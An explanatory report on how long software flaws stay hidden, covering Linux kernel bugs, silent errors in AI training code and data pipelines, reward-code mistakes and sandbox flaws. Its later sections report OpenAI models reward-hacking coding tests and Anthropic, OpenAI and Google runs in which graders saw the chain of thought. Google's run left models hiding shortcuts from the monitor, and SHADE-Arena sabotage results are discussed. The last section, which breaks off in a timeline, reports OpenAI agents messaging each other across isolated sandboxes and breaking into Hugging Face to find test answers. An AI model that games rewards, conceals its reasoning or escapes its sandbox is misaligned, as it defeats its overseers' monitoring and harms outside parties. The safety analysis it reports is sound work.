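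Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Lifetimes did differ by type when they pooled all 11 projects, but they attribute this to the mix of projects. A type that is common in a project where everything takes a long time to find will look hard to find in the pooled data. For example, violations of standard coding practice, such as endless loops, had the longest average lifetime in the pooled data but the shortest in Firefox. Iannone and colleagues found that input-checking flaws disappeared sooner and memory errors lasted longer, but they pooled more than a thousand projects, so their comparison has the same problem.

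The two Linux results conflict less than they seem to. In the Linux data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, concurrency flaws, which include race conditions, lasted an average of 1,905 days (5.2 years), almost exactly Qu's figure, and were also the longest-lived category. But even the shortest-lived category of Linux vulnerabilities in that data averaged 4.2 years, whereas Qu's data include many ordinary bugs that developers caught within months. Race conditions therefore stand out much less among flaws that have already escaped early detection than among bugs in general.

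The agreement is only partial, since the median lifetime was 2.6 years for race conditions in Qu's data and 4.6 years for the concurrency vulnerabilities. Qu also identified bug types from keywords in commit messages, and her eight types cover only about 13% of her bugs. Race conditions might last long partly because they are concentrated in poorly tested parts of the kernel. Comparing types within each part of the kernel would test this, but she does not report that comparison.

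### A bug that lasted 19 years

Qu reconstructs the history of a bug that stayed in the Linux kernel from August 2006 to August 2025. Patrick McHardy introduced it while fixing a deadlock (operations waiting for each other forever) in netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic.

Netfilter keeps a table of network connections. Each entry has a reference count, which records how many parts of the kernel are still using it, and the kernel frees the entry's memory when the count reaches zero. If the kernel stops partway through listing the table, it saves its place and adds one to the count of the entry it had reached. McHardy's change removed a step that lowered the count. If the kernel then stopped twice at the same entry, it added two to the count but later subtracted only one. The count could never return to zero, so the kernel never freed the entry.

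One leaked entry does little harm, and most listings didn't leak any. But the kernel waits for these counts to reach zero when it shuts down a container (an isolated environment for running programs), so a leak could make the shutdown hang forever. To reproduce the problem, Florian Westphal, who wrote the 2025 fix, ran a test that resizes the connection table repeatedly for about 20 minutes. Qu attributes the bug's long life to nobody having run that sequence before. The code lacked a single check that the entry was not the one already saved.

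The difficulty lies in noticing a flaw, since even old bugs typically need only a small repair like this one. Beale found that the median fix for a kernel vulnerability changed seven lines, whether the flaw was less than a year old or more than four.

Fixes also commonly introduce new flaws. Iannone and colleagues classified 37% of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities as bug fixes, judging by keywords in their descriptions. Among Linux commits of up to 320 lines, Beale found that fixes needed 1.1 to 1.5 times as many further fixes as ordinary commits of the same size. Developers usually catch faulty security fixes much sooner than they caught the netfilter bug. According to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), most of those identified in Linux were caught within 50 to 200 days, although a spelling mistake in one fix leaked data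 for 1,564 days.

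## Why can broken training code and data pipelines look healthy?

The netfilter bug stayed hidden for 19 years, but it caused an obvious failure, a container that would not shut down. A flaw in training code may never produce such a clear symptom. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far off the model's predictions are, and it usually continues to do so when part of the code is wrong. The program can therefore run to the end and the model can learn despite the flaw.

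### No known right answer

As Gwardys observed, nobody knows the correct output of training code beforehand. Engineers expect the loss to fall but can't say what it should be at step 50,000, and the loss also falls in many programs with bugs.

One programmer's code enlarged every training picture to 1,024 pixels square instead of the intended 224, giving each about 21 times as many pixels. Each step took much longer, but the loss and accuracy changed as they would in a normal run. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Training with Confidence*, the paper behind TrainCheck, a tool that monitors training runs for broken rules. They note that developers often cannot tell whether a step is slow because of a fault or because the job requires it.

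Before building the tool, the researchers collected 88 silent training errors. They searched closed GitHub issues for the words "correctness" and "silent", looked through programming forums, and read papers and blog posts by large developers. They kept cases that were well documented, had a known cause and seemed reproducible. Seventy came from GitHub, 16 from forums and two from industry reports.

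| Where the cause lay | Share of the 88 errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own training code | 32% |
| The training framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware or its drivers | 12% |
| The compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

A developer who tested only one of these layers thoroughly would therefore miss most of the errors. Many of the errors in users' own code were small. One script lacked the command that clears the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) after each step, so old adjustments carried over into new ones. Another set up the optimizer, the code that applies the adjustments, before transforming the model, so the optimizer updated the wrong weights.

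The percentages cover only errors that somebody managed to explain, because a search of closed issues leaves out the unsolved ones. The sample also includes very little private code from large AI companies. In many of the 88 cases, the fault took effect early in training but went unnoticed for a long time.

### Noisy metrics

The loss varies from batch to batch because some batches are harder than others, which makes a small, constant error difficult to see. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a thread on the forum of the training library PyTorch, a user trained an image-captioning model on batches of 64 examples, split into pieces in two different ways. The loss at the first step should have been the same, but it was 4.0953 with one split and 4.0978 with the other.

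The two runs differed by 0.06%, which the user could see only because they compared them at the first step, before anything else could make them diverge. An error in how the pieces were averaged caused the difference, and it also affected many other people's training.

Large jumps can be just as hard to interpret. In 2025 Marin, an open project training a model with 32 billion parameters (weights), published a loss curve with sharp spikes. Some people told the developers the run was doomed, while others whose judgement they trusted thought it was probably fine. The loss recovered quickly each time, and the developers eventually fixed the spikes by changing the model's design. Engineers who learn to ignore spikes will eventually miss a bug, though treating every spike as a bug wastes a lot of time.

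### Training partly compensates for an error

Training consists of many small steps, and later steps can correct earlier ones that went in a slightly wrong direction. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls this "a sort of stumbling walk" and uses it to defend a number format with poor precision. The argument works for rounding errors, which go in all directions, but the same tolerance can conceal a mistake that always pushes training in the same direction.

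In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this tolerance at ByteDance. They altered a tenth of the values in a training run, by 1% in one test and by 10% in another. At first, the loss was within 5% of an unaltered run's, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

BLOOM-176B is an example of how far a training run can go wrong while its loss curve looks healthy. BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained this language model in 2022 on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training. The model was too large for one GPU, so engineers split most of its layers across groups of GPUs. Each GPU in a group kept a full copy of some small layers, called layer norms, which hold less than 1% of the weights, and these copies were supposed to stay identical.

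The flaw was in gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients so that one odd batch can't change the model too much. For the layer norms, the optimizer clipped the gradients only on the first GPU in each group. If clipping was supposed to shrink all gradients to a quarter of their size, a layer-norm gradient of 0.08 would become 0.02 on the first GPU but stay at 0.08 on the others. Over thousands of steps, the GPUs' copies of the layer-norm weights became increasingly different.

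The training loss stayed normal because each GPU kept using its own copy, and the slices of other layers on that GPU presumably adapted to it. The damage would appear only when someone merged the pieces into a single model, either to deploy it or to continue training on a different arrangement of GPUs. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the flaw in a small model and found that the hidden damage grew during training. Merging the pieces raised the loss on held-out text by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000.

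The developers found the divergence after ten days, while investigating a different error. Training was due to last three and a half months, so they might otherwise have discovered it only at the end.

The paper gives the repair time as 12 days in one place and nine in another, while Jiang and colleagues' slides for a talk give four. The developers' records fit the shortest figure, at least for restarting the run. BigScience dates the start of training to 11 March 2022, so a discovery ten days later would fall on about 21 March. On 24 March a developer opened *Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022), a workaround that averaged the copies whenever the model used them. The first version had a bug that replaced each weight with the sum of all the copies. By the next day the developer had noticed this and planned to restart the training. The longer figures may include cleaning up afterwards.

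The flawed code was older than the run. According to Hugging Face, Olatunji Ruwase wrote the optimizer in January 2022, so the flaw was at most 12 weeks old when the workaround appeared. It may have been newer, because the optimizer was still changing. The log entry for its addition to DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training on many GPUs, lists several fixes to gradient clipping. That entry, *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, does not show which version BLOOM used.

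### Results judged against earlier flawed runs

When engineers have no known right answer to check a training run against, they compare it with previous runs. This can reveal a flaw added since those runs, but not one that affected all of them. Engineers also choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by trying them out on the existing code. If that code is flawed, the settings will suit the flaw, and a corrected version may look worse until someone retunes them.

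When the flaw is in a popular library, other people's results aren't an independent check either. This happened with gradient accumulation, a way of training on large batches with limited memory. The program splits a batch into pieces, calculates the gradient for each, and adds up the gradients before adjusting the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

Many libraries calculated the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) within each piece and then averaged those averages. This is correct only if every piece contains the same number of tokens to predict. In *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, a bug report for Hugging Face's Transformers library, a user called Atry gave the example of two texts with 11 and 101 tokens. A language model does not predict the first token of a text, so there are 10 predictions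 in one and 100 in the other. With invented losses, the calculation goes like this:

| | Predictions | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 10 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Long text | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Both, calculated correctly | 110 | 230 / 110 = 2.09 | 230 |
| Both, as an average of averages | | (3.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.50 | |

The flawed figure is 20% too high, but 2.50 is a believable loss. If the two losses were swapped, so that the short text was the easier one, the flawed figure would still be 2.50, but the true average would be 2.91.

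The error affects the model's weights as well as the reported number. The short text supplies 9% of the predictions but half of the training signal, so each of its predictions has ten times as much influence as one in the long text. As a result, the model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones. If both texts had 55 predictions, the error would disappear.

Daniel and Michael (2024), who develop Unsloth, a library for adapting existing language models, exposed the problem in *Bugs in LLM Training* by comparing runs that should have matched. They trained on batches of 16 texts, split into pieces in five different ways, and the loss was always higher with more pieces. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided. This showed that the division was at fault, rather than rounding errors, as a popular theory had claimed.

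### Three years from report to repair

Daniel and Michael credit the researcher Zhaofeng with discovering the gradient-accumulation error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. They published their fix on 15 October 2024 and noted on 17 October that they had worked with Hugging Face to correct its training code. It is unclear when the flawed calculation first entered the libraries.

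Several users had noticed the symptoms before the repair. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, one user suspected that the averaging was "plain wrong". Someone replied that it was the natural extension of how the loss already worked. The user then wondered whether the remaining differences came from batch normalisation and dropout, two standard components that can legitimately make results vary.

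Atry's report is also undated, but its number places it before the October 2024 repair. It got further than the previous report, as a Transformers maintainer agreed that the description was correct. However, the maintainers ruled out changing the loss in every model because this would break too much existing code. One of them added that automatic tests already confirmed accumulation gave the same results as a full batch. Those tests presumably used data on which the error cancels out, such as texts of equal length. An automatic process later marked the report as stale because nobody had commented recently.

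By then people responsible for the code knew about the flaw, so it was no longer strictly latent. But most users did not know, and their runs still looked normal. The delay after 2021 therefore came more from the difficulty of convincing people that the error mattered than from the difficulty of finding it. Once two developers had published matching and mismatching loss curves, the repair took days.

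The repaired version of Transformers divides the total loss by the number of predictions in all the pieces together, as Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains. That count also had an error, which Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected in late May 2026 by counting only the tokens that the model predicts. Counting the first token of each text as well would give 112 in the example above instead of the correct 110, and the loss would be 2.05, about 2% too low. The October 2024 repair introduced the count, so if the mistake was there from the beginning, it lasted about 19 months.

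Two programs that work correctly on their own can also produce errors when used together. Unsloth already scaled the loss to allow for gradient accumulation, but a setting in version 4.57 of Transformers caused a second reduction for some models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. If a batch were split into eight pieces, a second division would shrink the loss to an eighth of its proper size. A model could still learn fairly normally, because Adam, the most common type of optimizer, adjusts for the typical size of recent gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The clearest symptom was that the training loss did not match the loss on test data. A developer called mmathew23 wrote the fix, which Unsloth adopted on 15 November 2025.

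*Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL* describes another such problem in an experimental part of TRL, a Hugging Face reinforcement-learning library. One program generates the model's attempts in a low-precision number format, and another calculates the weight updates. If the second uses a different precision, it trains a model that is numerically slightly different from the one that made the attempts. This can happen without either program crashing or containing an obvious error.

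### A data loader that repeated its random numbers

A flaw in a data pipeline can be even less visible, because it can change the training data without necessarily making any single example look wrong. Developers of image models often crop, flip or distort each picture at random to add variety. Many used random numbers from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, while PyTorch loaded the pictures with several worker processes. On systems that create each worker by copying the main process, every worker received the same NumPy random state and so produced the same "random" numbers.

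The release notes for PyTorch 1.9 include a demonstration with four items and two workers. The first worker drew the numbers 340 and 7512 for its two items, and the second worker drew the same numbers for the other two. On the next pass through the data, PyTorch started new workers from the same unchanged state, so they both drew those two numbers again.

The loss of variety grows with the number of workers and passes through the data. If eight workers share 10,000 pictures, with one random crop for each picture, and training makes ten passes, the developer expects 100,000 independent draws. But every worker makes the same 1,250 draws and repeats them on each pass, so there are only 1,250 different draws in total.

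Every picture still looks like a normal crop, and the model still learns. It may do slightly worse on new pictures, but the developer could easily blame the dataset for that. Someone who loads the data in a single process while debugging will not see the repetition.

The problem became widely known in April 2021. Tanel Pärnamaa had searched public projects that combined the two libraries in this way and found the repetition in more than 95% of those simple enough to analyse. According to the blog post *The quest for PRNG*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy commented that deep-learning bugs "silently make results slightly worse".

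Some users had run into it much earlier. In the PyTorch forum thread *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?*, someone with eight workers noticed the same samples in eight successive batches. Another participant explained the copying and pointed to an option that gives each worker a different starting point. The thread is undated, but the user was upgrading to "pytorch3.1", presumably version 0.3.1, which suggests a date around 2018.

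It is debatable whether PyTorch itself had a bug. *The quest for PRNG* argues that the behaviour was a feature, and users could already avoid the repetition by setting the seeds themselves. PyTorch's developers nevertheless changed the default in version 1.9 (2021) so that each worker gets its own NumPy seed. Their first fix would have ended support for older versions of NumPy, so they wrote a second. In its log entry, PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding*, they gave as a reason that most users were unaware of the problem.

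The library's developers therefore knew about the flaw, and an option to prevent the repetition existed for years, but the flaw stayed hidden in thousands of training programs whose authors had never heard of it. Projects that stayed on an older version of PyTorch still had the flaw after the fix.

### Hardware faults that look like software bugs

A defective GPU can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The symptoms are so similar to those of a software bug that engineers may spend weeks looking for one that does not exist. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance with confirmed faults of this kind. Thirteen were found because they disrupted training, and ten had failed offline tests based on real training jobs.

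Some of these faults caused crashes, but in misleading places. In one case, a GPU made a mistake while sorting tokens between parts of a model. The program crashed only later, at a line where the sizes of two blocks of data did not match. Both that line and the sorting code were correct.

In another case, engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in the first two runs, not in the third or fourth, and then again in several later runs at different steps. A coding error would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. ByteDance's engineers usually blamed hardware only after ruling out every software explanation, because hardware faults are rare.

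Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many of the faults appeared only with certain operations, number formats and values. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts all looked normal. Zheng and colleagues also found that reducing the size of the job changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, which made it hard to reproduce a problem on fewer GPUs.

Rare errors are especially hard to trace. If corruption visibly affects the loss in one step out of 10,000, Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding the GPU responsible by repeating software tests would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

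A GPU that passes its tests on delivery may still develop faults later. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service. Another quarter appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The researchers attribute this to wear in the circuits.

Teams could also mistake a software bug for a hardware fault. Race conditions, among the longest-lived bugs in the Linux data, cause irregular failures too. A team that has lost weeks to a bad chip may be tempted to blame the next irregular spike on hardware and restart the run without fixing the bug that caused it.

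### Dates of the known cases

The dates below come from the developers' own pages where available. "Noticed" means the first known report by anyone, which may be well before the code's users learned of the flaw.

| Case | Introduced | Noticed | Fixed | How noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM's gradient clipping | January to March 2022 | About 21 March 2022 | Workaround on 24–25 March 2022; date of permanent fix unknown | Engineers were investigating another error |
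| Gradient accumulation in Transformers | Unknown | 2021 | About 17 October 2024 | Comparison with full-batch training |
| Repeated NumPy numbers in PyTorch | Unknown | Probably by 2018; widely known from April 2021 | Version 1.9, 2021 | Users saw repeated samples |
| Loss reduced twice in Unsloth | With Transformers 4.57; exact date unknown | Unknown | 15 November 2025 | Probably a mismatch between training and test losses |
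| Token over-count in Transformers | Probably October 2024 | Unknown | Late May 2026 | Unknown |
| ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs | Mostly through wear, at unknown dates | From before deployment to about a year after it | No repair; the faults are irreversible | Disrupted training, or tests based on real jobs |

Only the BLOOM flaw has reasonably firm dates for both its start and its discovery, and it was found by luck. In the two older library cases, at least three years passed between the first report and the repair, so the flaws must have lasted longer than that.

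Each of these cases became public because someone noticed the flaw, worked out the cause and chose to write about it. Most of the flaws were in open-source software that outsiders could inspect. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and an average of the flaws' lifetimes would mean little.

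## How long have flaws in reward code gone unnoticed?

The reward-code flaws that AI companies have described went unnoticed for between one night and perhaps five months. The one-night flaw occurred in 2019, when OpenAI was training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded most for the text people would like least. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a reversed reward would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary language, and the model went on writing fluent English. The people rating its texts had instructions to give very low marks to anything sexually explicit, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The flaw was obvious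 as soon as anyone looked, but the researchers were asleep and noticed it only when training had finished.

The flaws that companies have reported since then were much harder to see, because the models went on giving sensible answers.

### Training strengthens whatever the score favours

A flaw in reward code pushes a model towards particular behaviours, unlike the gradient-clipping flaw in BLOOM, which damaged the model without favouring any behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if the code scores a rare behaviour too highly, training can make it common.

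If 2% of a model's attempts exploit a loophole at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.5, the share grows to 13% after five rounds, 54% after ten and 99% after twenty. An engineer who reads 20 attempts at the start has a two-in-three chance of seeing no exploit. After twenty rounds the exploit would be obvious, but the model would already have learned it. Real training is less regular. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, a subject researchers have so far discussed mostly in qualitative terms.

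While OpenAI was training a model to complete unfinished programs so that they passed their tests, the model found two such loopholes that let it score well without doing the task. These reward hacks worked in nearly all of its training environments (an environment is a task together with its sandbox and reward code). A second language model monitored the first one's reasoning and actions, and each hack appeared as a large spike in the monitor's results. According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's 2025 paper on this work, the monitor was GPT-4o, which was less advanced than the model it monitored but still did much better than a monitor that could see only actions and outputs.

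### Why developers try not to score the chain of thought

This kind of monitoring works only while the model writes down what it is doing. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives low marks for admitting to a shortcut, the model can raise its score by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training will reinforce either. OpenAI found in 2025 experiments that direct pressure on the chain of thought can quickly teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concludes that developers should never apply such pressure, since even a little can be too much.

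Developers disagree about how much a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. Anthropic does not consider this a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general, because models often leave out important information. It makes the weaker claim that a model would have difficulty working through a complicated plan without writing down the steps.

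An error that shows a model's reasoning to a grader is unusually hard to notice because the grader may still score the task correctly, so the rewards and the finished work can look normal. If the model learns to hide something, engineers lose some of the evidence that would have revealed it.

### Anthropic's two errors

Anthropic tries to hide its models' reasoning from graders, but a technical error gave the reward code access to it in some of the environments it used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected about 8% of episodes, which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gives it only for Mythos Preview.

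Reward code that receives the reasoning does not necessarily use it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. A preference model, which is trained to predict which answer people would prefer, may be affected by any text it receives. Anthropic confirms that preference models received the reasoning in some cases but does not say how many. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which the error could have changed the reward.

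Anthropic had already reported a smaller error of the same kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, states that the reward signal took account of the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Redwood Research thinks that even so few episodes could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, since they came near the end.

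Redwood Research also lists a third case, involving the older model Claude Opus 4. That exposure seems to have come from unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training on the reasoning, so it is doubtful that the code contained a mistake.

### Did the errors change Anthropic's models?

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets, but considers it plausible.

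Some test results are consistent with an effect. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. When the monitor could see its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed both tasks undetected 18% of the time, more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that, in attempts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about zero to 3.8% with Mythos Preview.

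These comparisons cannot isolate the error's effect, because the models also differed in many other ways. Anthropic's system card gives two other possible explanations for Opus 4.6's reticence. The model had learned early in training from the reasoning of previous models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers. Anthropic probably did not yet know about the larger error when it wrote the card.

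The system card also describes a test for hidden codes in the model's reasoning. Researchers trained two copies of an early version of Opus 4.6 on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one copy with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase that should have destroyed any code in the wording. The copies scored about the same. This is good evidence that the model was not using a hidden code for mathematics, but the test would not detect a model that leaves out reasoning that would reflect badly on it.

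Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood Research's essay, suspects that Anthropic's models do put less of their reasoning in writing than OpenAI's, but he doubts that the accidents are the main cause. He thinks the models do not sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so training that improves the answers also changes the reasoning.

### Dating the larger error

Anthropic has not published when it introduced, found or fixed the larger error, but the dates of its models and documents give rough limits.

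Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by 6 February 2026, so the error must have been in use before then. Anthropic disclosed it 60 days later, on 7 April. It probably discovered the error between those dates, because the system card, which was revised as late as 10 February, mentions only the smaller error in its discussion of scored reasoning.

Anthropic does not list Opus 4.5, whose version number contains the date 1 November 2025, among the affected models. If it was unaffected, the faulty environments probably came into use after its training, at most about five months before the disclosure. The faulty code could be older if someone wrote it for environments that Anthropic had not yet used. The error may also have been hidden for only some weeks.

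The error lasted five months, which is less than the median of about eight months for recorded Linux kernel bugs, but it affected three leading models. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error while training Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, although it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation.

### OpenAI's search of its old training runs

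In the same essay, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intention to misbehave. OpenAI later turned out to have made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's own account of the mistake, which the company had shared as a draft.

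In this case, language models graded transcripts, and their scores affected the reward. During part of the training of several recent OpenAI models, these graders had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it checked past runs with a program it had built to detect this kind of training.

It is unclear how long the mistake lasted, because Redwood Research's review doesn't include a start date. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and the review was published by 20 May, so the search must have found the problem within about three months of the launch. But the mistake may have begun with an earlier model.

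OpenAI has two main arguments that it did little harm:

1. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as those graders agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
2. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found the same score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

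OpenAI supported these arguments with experiments in which it deliberately scored the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model did, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

### Why Redwood Research was mostly reassured

Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. A large effect on the graders would have shown up in the first comparison, and general damage to the reasoning should have lowered the monitorability score.

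Redwood Research's remaining doubts are about small and selective effects. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of attempts, so comparing them could not reveal that seeing the reasoning had changed the score in another 1%. Redwood Research also describes a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score only then. Training could teach it to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same.

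In that scenario, the grader would penalise 0.0015% of all attempts (1.5% × 0.1%), or 15 in a million. The review gives ten times this figure, evidently by mistake. But even a tiny fraction of a very large run can be a lot of training. Redwood Research supposes a run of ten trillion tokens and a grader that changes its score in 1% of the affected attempts. The attempts with changed scores would then contain 1.5 billion tokens, or 150 million at the power-seeking example's rate of 0.1%. The review argues that OpenAI's real training may be so large that such a fraction still exceeds the amount of reinforcement learning in almost any published study of the problem.

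OpenAI's experiments partly address this objection, and Redwood Research finds them compelling for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear faster than those properties. Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the training suppressed such admissions, or other worrying remarks, at about 3%. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that a model had bad goals, which later models trained on its output could inherit.

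The review also requires some trust in OpenAI, which did not publish all of its evidence. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on these accidents. Learning from earlier models' reasoning, or training on answers in a way that also affects the reasoning, could plausibly do more harm than a grader that saw 1.5% of the attempts.

### A measured effect at Google

Google has published the clearest evidence that accidentally scoring a model's reasoning can change that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

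Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused its silence about them in the original run.

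If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Taken without mention | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |

In this calculation, the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned falls by only 10%. The 61% drop may be larger because, in the passage Cheng quotes, it refers to the frequency of words related to cheating. A model that once discussed a shortcut at length and now mentions it in passing uses fewer of these words, but it still mentions the shortcut. Anyone who judged the run by word frequency would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

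### Size, duration and effect

| Incident | Share of attempts exposed | Time hidden | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, larger error | About 8% for Mythos Preview; unknown for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Probably some weeks to five months | Unknown; no published comparison with corrected training |
| Anthropic, smaller error | Less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6 | Unknown; found by February 2026 | Unknown |
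| OpenAI | 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Unknown; found by May 2026 | None detected in graders' scores or the monitorability score |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of the total |

The strongest measured effect comes from a Google run that produced no released model. It was probably strongest partly because Google's penalty directly targeted shortcuts, so the model could gain by not mentioning them. A model gains much less by hiding something from a grader that judges the quality of an office document. Google also had a comparable run without the flaw. Anthropic has not reported such a run for any of its affected models, and OpenAI has reported one only for GPT-5.4 Instant. Google's figures therefore cannot predict how much the other companies' models changed, even after adjusting for the share of attempts exposed.

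Effects can also go unnoticed because nobody has a test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had an exceptional ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Google has not linked that ability to a scoring error.

### The goblin reward

The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models is a borderline case of flawed reward code, because the "Nerdy" reward that caused it ran as written. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the reward faulty, which is a fair description of the result.

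The symptom was visible to millions of users. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* dates the first signs to shortly after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A single goblin in an answer seemed harmless. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI first connected the symptom to its cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The cause therefore went unrecognised for about four months after the first affected release, plus the time the reward had been in use during training.

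One strong clue was that ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words. OpenAI identified the reward responsible from this comparison.

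Besides removing the reward, OpenAI filtered out training data that contained creature words. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, but employees noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. A habit of leaving things out of its reasoning would have been harder to notice.

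## How long have flaws in sandboxes, test harnesses and serving systems gone unnoticed?

The flaws that developers have dated in these systems went unnoticed for four weeks to a year and a half. Anthropic's serving bugs were found fastest, because users were reading the answers. Flaws in a popular programming test lasted longest, because their only symptom was a wrong score. OpenAI took ten weeks to understand what its AI agents had done, counting from the first known message that one agent left for others in a supposedly isolated system. Some of the flaws the agents used may have been years old.

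### A message board in OpenAI's sandboxes

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes have no direct internet access. Models sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and downloads new ones. Sandboxes that should have been separate from each other therefore shared one service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used that service to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet. In July 2026, agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

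| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case | – |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking others for a missing file | 0 |
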